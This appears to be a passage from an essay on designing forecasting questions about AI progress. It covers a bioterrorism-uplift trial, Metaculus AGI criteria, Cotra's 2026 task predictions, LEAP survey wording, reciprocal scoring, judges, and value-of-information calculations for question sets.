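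Trials are also slow. This one took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four leading models while it was under way. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The co-author proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while developers continue to run benchmarks on every model. This would work only for releases that a company can restrict later, because a model that anyone can download can't be withdrawn if a trial reveals a danger.

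### Committing to an update in advance

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters about the target, the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later they told the forecasters how the trial had turned out and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

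Even this small fall may not be entirely due to the trial, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions. A small fall is reasonable because the forecast target includes accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with beginners using AI, and because a deliberate attack also requires someone who wants to carry one out. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert test results into estimates of risk, using a model based on historical cases and expert judgment.

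The forecasters then estimated the probability of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models produced various results. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group finished the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group finished, and 1.3 percent if half of the participants finished. They did not expect rates as high as 25 percent soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

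These answers are useful because people can easily explain away a result once they know it. Someone who had feared AI could dismiss a small effect by saying that eight weeks was too short, and someone who had not could dismiss a large one because the researchers supplied the materials. Both objections are reasonable, but people who hold them should give the same estimate for every possible result beforehand. If most forecasters do so, the trial is a poor proxy for the target and the money would be better spent on a different trial.

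Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that 25 percent of the AI group will finish the trial, and otherwise expects 5 percent to finish. On these estimates, the trial question has about 0.7 percent of the maximum VOI, a tenth of the figure for the Virology Capabilities Test if a pass is also 10 percent likely. The benchmark looks far more informative only because the experts said a pass would multiply the risk by five.

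The experts probably would not have raised their estimate as much as they said they would. Parry and colleagues began their survey after August 2025, when AI had already matched the virologists. Their forecasters' median was still 0.3 percent, the same as the experts' estimate before the pass, although the new question covered a wider range of outbreaks. Judging by the published summaries, the two groups were mostly or entirely different people, and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about o3's result. The match is therefore only weak evidence that the experts overstated how much the benchmark would change their estimate. Asking the original 46 experts again would be a much better test.

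Companies could make the same kind of commitment. The trial's co-author suggests that they should consider which results would require stronger safeguards, and develop those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

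## Can one ask about the target itself and let people judge the outcome?

Biosecurity experts probably expected AI passing the virology benchmark to change their minds more than it did. A question writer might avoid proxies like this benchmark by asking about the target itself, for example whether AI has reached general intelligence. Someone then has to decide what counts as a "yes", either by listing tests in advance or by letting people judge the evidence later.

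### Metaculus' four tests

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a well-known example of a list of tests. Its background text, reprinted in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), describes how widely experts disagreed. In one survey, half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth did not give a 50% chance until 2100 or later. The author hoped to narrow that range, and a list of tests gives everyone the same event to forecast.

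| Test | What the AI system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass as human, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90 percent on sentences that take common sense to interpret |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students from images of the exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this old Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play |

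A single system has to pass all four tests. It must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developer settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

The system must pass every test, so the date depends on whichever test it passes last. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that models had passed every test except the Atari game. If he was right, a rule requiring only three of the four tests would already have resolved "yes".

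Montezuma's Revenge may not be much of a challenge for today's models. Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost of finishing Portal, a much newer game than Montezuma's Revenge, at $571. But neither result counts, because the criteria name Montezuma's Revenge, and developers have little reason to spend time on that game. It has also attracted few forecasters. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a related question with a limit of 30 minutes, had 62 forecasters in late 2025, compared with almost 1,700 for the general-AI question.

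Mollick's count is also generous on the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each of the four judges in the Loebner finals questioned a chatbot and a person for 25 minutes, and the chatbot had to fool half of them. Even a chatbot that nobody could tell from a person would fail about 31 percent of the time, because if each judge guessed at random, the chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 11/16.

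The organizers last held the contest in 2019, and Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* resolved as ambiguous. The problem with the SAT test is that outsiders usually cannot check how many exams a developer's training data contained.

### What the forecast date means

The median forecast on Metaculus was 2026 in February 2025, April 2027 in September 2025, and September 3, 2027 around the middle of 2026, when the question was still open. It moved later while AI was improving quickly. Some of this shift is expected, because each month without a "yes" rules out the earliest dates. But the median also depends on when someone chooses to run the tests, which has little to do with how capable AI is.

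Critics say the date forecasts only when a system will pass these four tests. All four are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do a week of office work. Defenders reply that a unified system able to do such different things could probably do many others. This reply is less convincing because the rules allow developers to train one model specifically for the four tests.

The date could also come too late, because a chatbot has to hide some of its abilities to pass as human. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that knowing the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. A reader of the Loebner post argued that people should worry about the complete automation of AI research instead, because it matters more and a system capable of it could soon learn to pass the test anyway.

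Metaculus has a stronger version of the question, with a median of November 8, 2030. The Turing test in this version lasts two hours and includes images and audio, according to a mirror of the question on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The question's author and two experts can also settle this version by vote, even if nobody has run the test.

Some forecasts of general AI have neither a list nor a judge. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the latest State of AI Report predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2027 without defining it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median date is 2050, but its forecast is for AI that beats experts in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. We can't tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from disagreement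 about AI and how much from different definitions.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI. The paper also describes a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, under which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Requiring eight rather than all ten keeps one or two neglected tasks from deciding the answer. A system with an independent 80 percent chance of doing each task would have a 68 percent chance of doing at least eight, but only an 11 percent chance of doing all ten.

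### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Along with her numerical forecasts for 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted which of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She chose two tasks in each of five fields, an easier one that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing and a harder one that she put at about 20 percent. She scored these predictions as of August 13 on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

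| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
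| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a game as good as ones she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad problem was the easiest to score, because several AI systems had perfect marks. The mathematics paper was much harder to score. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, so Cotra at first thought they had done this task too. Several people then told her that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and considers the prediction "beaten in spirit", but its wording required AI to "write a paper".

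It was unclear whether AI had organized a birthday party, because nobody had reported one. Fable thought it probably had, without anyone documenting it. Sol thought it had not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She was much surer that AI had not organized a wedding, because people have a commercial reason to automate weddings and she would have heard about the first one.

Using AI to help with the scoring also caused problems. Fable first judged that AI had managed the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. It helps to ask an AI judge for evidence as well as a verdict.

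Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). A strict scorer would have counted two by mid-August. A generous one, who also accepted the visual novel, the party and the paper, would have counted five with more than four months to go. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but that figure depends partly on how one scores the doubtful cases. Her forecast for the paper would get a Brier score of 0.64 if the paper counts and 0.04 if it does not.

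Cotra says in a footnote that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems." As with benchmarks, a list of such tasks tends to make AI look closer to doing a whole job than it is. The wedding task is a useful exception because it involves changing plans and other people's preferences, but someone still has to judge whether the wedding was a success.

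### Asking a panel to look back

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tried a question that its own members would settle later. The question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

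The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28 percent to choose "slow". When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress. Readers objected that a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true in full, and that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote, for example, does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of panelists will choose "slow" also gives the same answer as someone who is 99 percent sure.

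The relation between the two numbers is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability that "rapid" really will be the best match, a is the share of panelists who would choose it in that case, and b is the share who would choose it anyway. The expected share always equals p only if the panel is unanimous and right, with a = 100 percent and b = 0. Suppose an expert expects a to be 80 percent and b to be 15 percent. An answer of 23 percent then means that the expert gives rapid progress a probability of only (23 − 15)/(80 − 15), or about 12 percent. With a at 95 percent and b at 2 percent, the same answer means about 23 percent. The institute did not ask for a or b, so nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from their answers.

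By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, published a few days after the correction, explains the problem in detail.

Another objection was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic thought this could lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would, and that those who expected less than the slow scenario had no suitable option. One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario.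 That makes the question answerable, but the results still cannot distinguish people who expect the slow scenario from those who expect almost no progress.

A panelist in 2030 may also find that AI fits different scenarios in different fields. In Cotra's August scoring, AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics but still far from being able to handle wedding planning. If progress stays that uneven, the vote will depend on which abilities each panelist thinks matter most.

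The institute also has to keep the panel together past 2028, when its surveys are due to end. And if the forecasters also vote on the outcome, they have a reason to choose the scenario they predicted. With more than 300 experts, one vote changes the result by at most a third of a percentage point, but many panelists could be tempted to vote the same way.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. Asking for a date avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, though someone still has to judge when the scenario has arrived.

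### Reciprocal scoring

A question about 2030 takes years to resolve, and one about 2100 resolves too late to be useful for scoring. *Reciprocal scoring* instead compares each forecast with other people's forecasts. Organizers form two groups of skilled forecasters that do not communicate with each other, ask each person to predict the other group's median estimate, and reward those who come closest. If everyone expects the other group to be honest and well informed, a person's best guess at its median is usually their own best estimate of the truth, so they have a reason to think hard about a question that may never resolve.

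Scoring forecasters against another group's forecast is a problem when a forecaster knows better than the group. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. If organizers had used that figure to score another forecaster, who correctly thought the chance was 80 percent, that forecaster would have scored better by reporting 2.3 percent.

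| Forecast | Squared error against the superforecasters' 2.3% | Brier score once it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |

Under reciprocal scoring, that forecaster would have scored best by reporting 2.3 percent instead of the better estimate. The panel's 2030 question has less of this flaw because the panelists will vote after seeing what happened. Reciprocal scoring is therefore safer where skilled forecasters have a good record, but on AI they have often been too cautious.

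### Named judges

Some questions depend on the judgment of one or two people. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves "yes" if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, acknowledges that AI has succeeded. Traders discussed whether a new model could qualify by solving problems from a past Olympiad. One thought Yudkowsky might accept this because he had written about a technical capability "existing" at the end of 2025. The traders were forecasting both what AI would do and how a judge would interpret his own words.

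A judge can also settle a question about what AI *could* do if someone tried. If nobody runs a suitable test for Manifold's *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?*, the question's author resolves it to his own probability that one engineer could have built such a system from existing AI in four months. If he says 60 percent, a "yes" share pays out 60 percent of its full value. He promised not to trade on the question, since he could otherwise profit from his own verdict.

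The choice of judges matters. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve "yes" if "industry experts" agreed that it had been reached. One trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Huang and Brockman would ordinarily count as industry experts, and their companies benefit when people believe that AGI has arrived. The rule also didn't specify which experts counted or how many had to agree, so the market's creator could have found support for either answer.

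Adding judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all work for AI companies or all read the same commentators, the figure could be close to 80 percent. Metaculus lets the question's author pick the two experts who join him in voting on the outcome, which makes it more likely that they share his views. A panel would be harder to bias if each side of the dispute chose one member and both accepted the third.

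### Fixed criteria compared with judges

Fixed criteria are usually clearer than people's judgment. Two people who disagree about AGI can agree on whether a model has explored all 24 rooms of a game. But fixed criteria can become unclear when the world changes, as happened when the Loebner contest ended. Judges can adapt to such changes, though their standards can shift too. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the weak-AGI question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020, mainly because of GPT-3, which few people would now call generally intelligent.

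Developers can manipulate either method. They can train a model to pass a fixed list without making it more capable in general, and they can pressure a judge or make a confident announcement that is hard to check. Metaculus' rules are vulnerable to both, since a developer's "credible statement" can settle the question. Judges who publish their reasons and have no money at stake are harder to influence, and asking them to rule on a few hypothetical cases beforehand would show forecasters how they interpret the question.

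Asking about the target and letting fallible judges decide the outcome can be more informative than asking about a proxy with clear criteria. Suppose someone gives the target a 50 percent chance. A proxy question that gives the same answer as the target 70 percent of the time, whether or not the target comes true, has 12 percent of the maximum VOI. If judges assess the target directly and are right 80 percent of the time, their verdict has 28 percent of the maximum. Errors reduce the VOI equally whether they come from the criteria or from the judges. But it is hard to know how often judges are right about something as loosely defined as AGI, because there is no better answer to compare theirs with.

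People can also use a judge to check a list of criteria. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves once the stronger Metaculus question does. The answer is "no" if its author is comfortable calling the system that met the criteria AGI. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76 percent, but very little money was behind that figure, so it is poor evidence about the Metaculus question. With more forecasters and a trusted panel, the same arrangement would give people a running estimate of how well a list matches what they care about.

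## How does one put together a set of questions for one concern?

Fixed criteria and judges each miss part of what an asker cares about, so forecasters often ask several questions about one concern. Good Judgment calls such a set a *question cluster*. Its staff take a broad question and ask about separate events that bear on it, in politics, the economy, finance, security and information. In Luckbox, Warren Hatch uses Amazon as an example. Analysts usually value the company with a fixed model based on dividends, cash flow and similar figures. A cluster adds questions about what the model leaves out, such as the risk of a regulatory crackdown or a change in labor relations.

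Hatch writes that aggregating the answers gives a forecast on the broad question, but he does not explain how. Simply averaging them would make little sense. If superforecasters give a crackdown a 20 percent chance and a strike a 40 percent chance, the average of 30 percent is not the probability of anything. Whoever combines the answers has to decide how much each one should change their view of Amazon.

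### From scenarios to measurable signals

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe a more explicit method in *Future Indices*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They began with scenarios for 2025. They combined two issues, whether tensions between the US and China would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline, and dropped one of the four combinations as unlikely. They then broke each scenario into "predictors", the near-term trends that would lead to it, and found metrics for each predictor. For rising tensions they used trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

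A crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could forecast these metrics on CSET's site, Foretell. CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with an extension of each past trend:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the forecast departed from the projection by about 0.9 interval widths, in the direction of higher tensions. Dividing by the interval's width puts dollars and visas on the same scale. It also gives a departure from a steady trend more weight than an equally large departure from an erratic one.

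The four metrics for tensions had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, which average about 0.6. If trade counts for half and the airspace flights for a tenth, the average rises to 0.8. Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into a score for each scenario because they thought this would magnify errors.

They were probably right, judging by their own figures. They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But averaging the predictors, with each counted for or against a scenario, puts the scenario with falling tensions first, at 0.86, compared with 0.33 and −0.86 for the other two. Nearly all of its lead comes from one metric, remote jobs for software engineers, whose trend departure was 5.2 in the first year of the pandemic. Unlike VOI, trend departure measures only how surprising a figure would be. The jobs figure was very surprising, but mostly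 because of the pandemic.

After 16 of the metric questions had resolved, CSET reported early signs that the crowd could tell when a metric would leave its past trend. That is a small sample, and the result does not test whether the metrics were informative about the scenarios.

### The steps in order

The following procedure starts from a decision instead of a scenario, and adds checks for the problems that have spoiled AI forecast questions.

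1. Name the decision, the date by which someone has to make it, and the target it depends on.
2. List the events that would change the decision maker's mind about the target, in either direction.
3. Draft several measures of each event before choosing one.
4. For each measure, imagine a "yes" although the target is false, and a "no" although it is true.
5. Check who will publish the answer, and how old the starting figure is.
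6. Estimate how much VOI each question adds to the others, and drop those that add little.
7. Write rules for late results, partial results and tests that get replaced.

### A set for "AI research becomes largely automated"

Suppose a foundation that pays for AI safety research has to choose in April 2028 between three-year fellowships and projects that finish within a year. The fellowships would produce results too late if AI research became largely automated by the end of 2029. Ajeya Cotra offered a usable definition of such automation on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She counts research as almost fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. She gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026. No company is likely to fire its technical staff to test this, so the foundation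 needs forecast questions about other things.

Its staff put the target at 30 percent. They would change their minds if AI could do much longer technical work, showed good research judgment, or sped up research a lot, or if AI companies began to need fewer researchers.

Each of these can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can decide the answer. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR survey about AI use that same quarter, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A question about whether AI had more than doubled people's output could resolve "yes" if output is measured by code or speed, and "no" if it is measured by value.

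Imagining false answers helps most with the hiring question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the share of new hires at 15 top technology companies who had at most a year's experience. That share had fallen to 7 percent, from 15 percent in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7 percent through 2040. Some panelists attributed the fall to AI and others to the wider economy, so a low share could easily be a false "yes". The foundation could instead ask whether an AI developer cuts its research staff while spending more on computing, since an economic slump would usually reduce both.

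| Question about the end of 2027 | What it catches | What it misses | How it could fail to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: does METR put a public model's time horizon at 320 hours or more? | Long technical work with checkable answers | Choosing what to study; private models | METR may have no tasks that are long enough |
| Judgment: on at least 10 of 20 open problems, do experts rate AI's research as highly as experienced researchers', without knowing whose it is? | Designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions | Leading a research program for years | Nobody pays for the test, or the experts recognize AI's writing |
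| Assessment: does an outside evaluator estimate that AI makes a leading developer's progress at least three times as fast? | The combined effect of AI on real research | Developers that admit no evaluators | The developer redacts the estimate |
| Hiring: does a leading developer cut its research staff while spending more on computing? | Whether managers trust AI enough to do without people | Companies that keep staff to supervise AI | Companies may report only their total staff |

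The 320 hours equal eight working weeks. If METR's latest trend continued from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach roughly 350 hours by the end of 2027. That is close enough to 320 hours to leave the answer uncertain, so the question is worth asking.

The foundation can then write the rules. It could accept results published by March 31, 2028 for models released by the end of 2027. If METR can give only a lower bound, a bound above 320 hours would count as "yes". The foundation itself would have to book and pay the experts for the judgment test. It could also ask the evaluator to get the developer's permission beforehand to publish whether the result is above or below three, even if the developer redacts the rest.

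For hiring, the foundation could use total staff as a fallback and allow for delays in the data. When CSET asked about machine-learning job postings in the second half of 2021, it was still waiting for that year's first-quarter figure.

Rules for replacing a test matter because very little evidence may remain once the test is saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of AI autonomy were saturated by February 2026, so the company judged its model mainly by a survey of only 16 staff members.

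### Why a second benchmark adds little

The foundation might be tempted to add another software benchmark, since benchmarks are cheap and resolve cleanly. The value of doing so depends on what the first benchmark has already told it:

VOI of both = VOI of the first + P(first "yes") × VOI of the second after a "yes" + P(first "no") × VOI of the second after a "no"

Imagine 1,000 possible futures, with AI research largely automated in 300 of them. The time horizon reaches 320 hours in 240 of those 300, and in 280 of the other 700. A "yes" to the question of whether the time horizon reaches 320 hours therefore raises the probability of automation from 30 percent to 240/520, or 46 percent, and a "no" lowers it to 60/480, or 12.5 percent.

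A second benchmark reaches its threshold as often as the time horizon does, in 240 of the automated futures and 280 of the others, so it has the same VOI on its own. But the two results match in 934 of the 1,000 futures. Both reach their thresholds in 228 of the automated futures and 259 of the others. Once the time horizon has reached its threshold, learning that the second benchmark has too raises the probability of automation only from 46 to 47 percent.

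The judgment test is a weaker question on its own. It comes out "yes" in 60 percent of the automated futures and 30 percent of the others. However, its errors are independent of those of the time horizon question. After a "yes" on the time horizon, the judgment test raises the probability from 46 to 63 percent if the answer is "yes" and lowers it to 33 percent if it is "no". The table gives invented figures for the whole set, with VOI as a percentage of the maximum, under the assumption that all the questions except the second benchmark err independently.

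| Question | "Yes" if automated | "Yes" if not | VOI alone | VOI added to the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 80% | 40% | 11.6% | – |
| Second software benchmark | 80% | 40% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Judgment test | 60% | 30% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Outside assessment | 50% | 10% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Hiring | 30% | 15% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

On its own, the judgment test has about half the VOI of the second benchmark, but it adds more than four times as much to the set. The hiring question looks poor on both measures, though it still adds more than the second benchmark.

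Using a set of questions can also change the decision. Suppose the foundation will switch to short projects if the probability of automation passes 40 percent. If it asked only about the time horizon, a "yes" would be enough to make it switch. But if the answer to that question were "yes" and the answers to the other three were "no", the probability would be 18 percent and the foundation would keep the fellowships. Four "yes" answers would bring the probability to about 94 percent. That figure is probably too high, because some errors would affect more than one answer. For example, excitement about AI could lead managers to cut staff too early and also make experts more generous.

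Real benchmarks overlap a good deal. Cotra worked out that a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index would correspond to about 85 percent on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. For any benchmark in the index that was far from saturation, her median forecast was the score her index forecast implied. Asking her about ten such benchmarks would have added little information to the index forecast.

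### AI Digest's 2026 survey

Epoch AI describes the concern behind AI Digest's 2025 survey as something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities and then a range of dangers. Five of the survey's 11 questions were about benchmarks and four were about OpenAI's risk ratings. In announcing the 2026 survey, the AI Futures Project lists its topics as benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Uplift is a new topic and is much closer to the concern than benchmark scores are. Risk ratings are not on the list, which is understandable after the trouble with OpenAI's changing categories.

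The benchmark questions changed too. The 2025 survey used RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified for software, while the software engineering question for 2026 asks about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Another 2026 question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks at the time. The mathematics question moved to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Using the index and Tier 4 postpones saturation, but the two questions overlap because Tier 4 is part of the index.

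Tier 4 did not stay hard for long. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market version of the question, traders at one point put the chance of a score of 90 percent or more by the end of 2026 at 4 percent. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4. The market's rules accept an updated version only if it has "comparable difficulty", so this score counts only if the revised version is about as hard as the original.

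For public opinion, the survey uses a YouGov poll. The formula, from Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, is the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the reverse. Unlike in the Gallup question, AI does not have to compete with other issues. The rules also accept a poll about AI's "positive vs negative effect on society", which makes the question more likely to resolve, but the change in wording could move the result even if nobody changes their mind.

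The METR question is the most carefully designed. It uses every model that set a record in the 12 months before the latest record-setting release, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. One unusually high result therefore matters less than it would in a question about the longest horizon. But the answer is harder to interpret. Records of 5, 10 and 20 hours at equal intervals over 11 months give a doubling time of 5.5 months. If the middle record is instead 5.5 hours and comes in the eighth month, the doubling time is 6.8 months, although the first and last records are unchanged. One trader on Manifold had a firm view of the horizon at the end of 2026 but could not work out which answer to choose.

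The survey needed rules for missing data. Nikola informally polled about a dozen METR staff on what the time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and on average they gave only about a 60 percent chance that such a question would resolve without ambiguity, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. The rules let comparable new METR tasks settle the question. They also let the resolver, Eli Lifland, count a model released in 2026 but tested later, unless the delay gave it an unfair advantage, such as tools that did not exist in 2026.

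The fitted line gives an answer even if METR stops publishing. In early 2026, a trader calculated that the question would then resolve to 3.7 months, based on the seven records in the year before Claude Opus 4.6. That answer would be valid but would mostly describe 2025. A rule that guarantees an answer should also limit how old the data can be.

### What a broad set costs

Writing good questions takes time. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* gives this as one reason companies have given up on internal prediction markets. It also describes a tournament that FFI, Norway's defense research institute, began in 2017, with 240 questions and 1,375 participants over three years. The whole tournament took less than half a year of one researcher's work, most of it spent on the questions. Assuming a 1,700-hour year, that is less than four hours per question, which is little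 time for anyone facing a large decision. Commissioned tests, like the foundation's judgment test, would cost far more.

AI can reduce the work of writing questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that the company FutureSearch built. AI agents started from 2,500 items, mostly news articles, then searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked that each question was good, unambiguous and possible to resolve. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. Human forecasters reviewed a sample of 149 and accepted about three-quarters. They called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting and 8 percent flawed.

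FutureSearch did not test its questions for relevance to a decision. The paper calls for "consequential" questions, meaning questions that exercise skills useful for important forecasts. It lists "decision-relevant" only as a secondary quality, because usefulness depends on who is deciding. That is reasonable for FutureSearch's purpose of comparing AI forecasters. For the same reason, FutureSearch wanted outcomes as unrelated as possible, whereas the questions in a cluster should all bear on one target and differ in their errors. FutureSearch's questions fell into 12 topics, none of which was AI.

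One experiment in the paper comes closer to a cluster. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one, and another model researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was given these answers. Part of the gain may come from the additional research, which took place two days later, but the result still suggests that AI can find helpful subquestions. The foundation could start from its list of mind-changing events and check how much VOI each draft question adds to the set.

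### Who will answer, and who will use the answers

Informative questions don't necessarily attract many forecasters. The 2025 survey's questions drew hundreds of answers in the survey itself but only about 8 to 15 each on Metaculus. An organization that wants forecasts for every question in a cluster will often have to pay people or use AI to make them.

AI forecasters are now good enough to make this a serious option. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that they had matched superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the market questions in ForecastBench, an ongoing test that gives forecasters the current market price. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it. A newly written question about research judgment has no market price to copy, so these scores are a poor guide to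 how well AI would answer it.

Probabilities may also be the smaller part of what decision makers need. CSET found that policymakers had not adopted crowd forecasting as a regular tool, partly because they need context to see why a probability matters. Many organizations would benefit from the first four steps of the procedure even if they never collected a forecast.

A question that captures one's concern may be better answered by some method other than forecasting. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, ranks questions by importance and sorts the most important into those that suit a forecasting tournament and those that need a rough calculation, a longer research project or data collection. The date by which AI designs will account for 15 percent of US patents has the top rating and is listed as a question for research and data collection.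 The lowest rating goes to the date of a perfect score on MMLU, although that question would be easy to put on a forecasting site.

According to Page and colleagues, such sets can also help policymakers who disagree about whether a scenario is coming but agree on what to do if it is. These policymakers can choose the signals together and decide in advance which answers should make them act.
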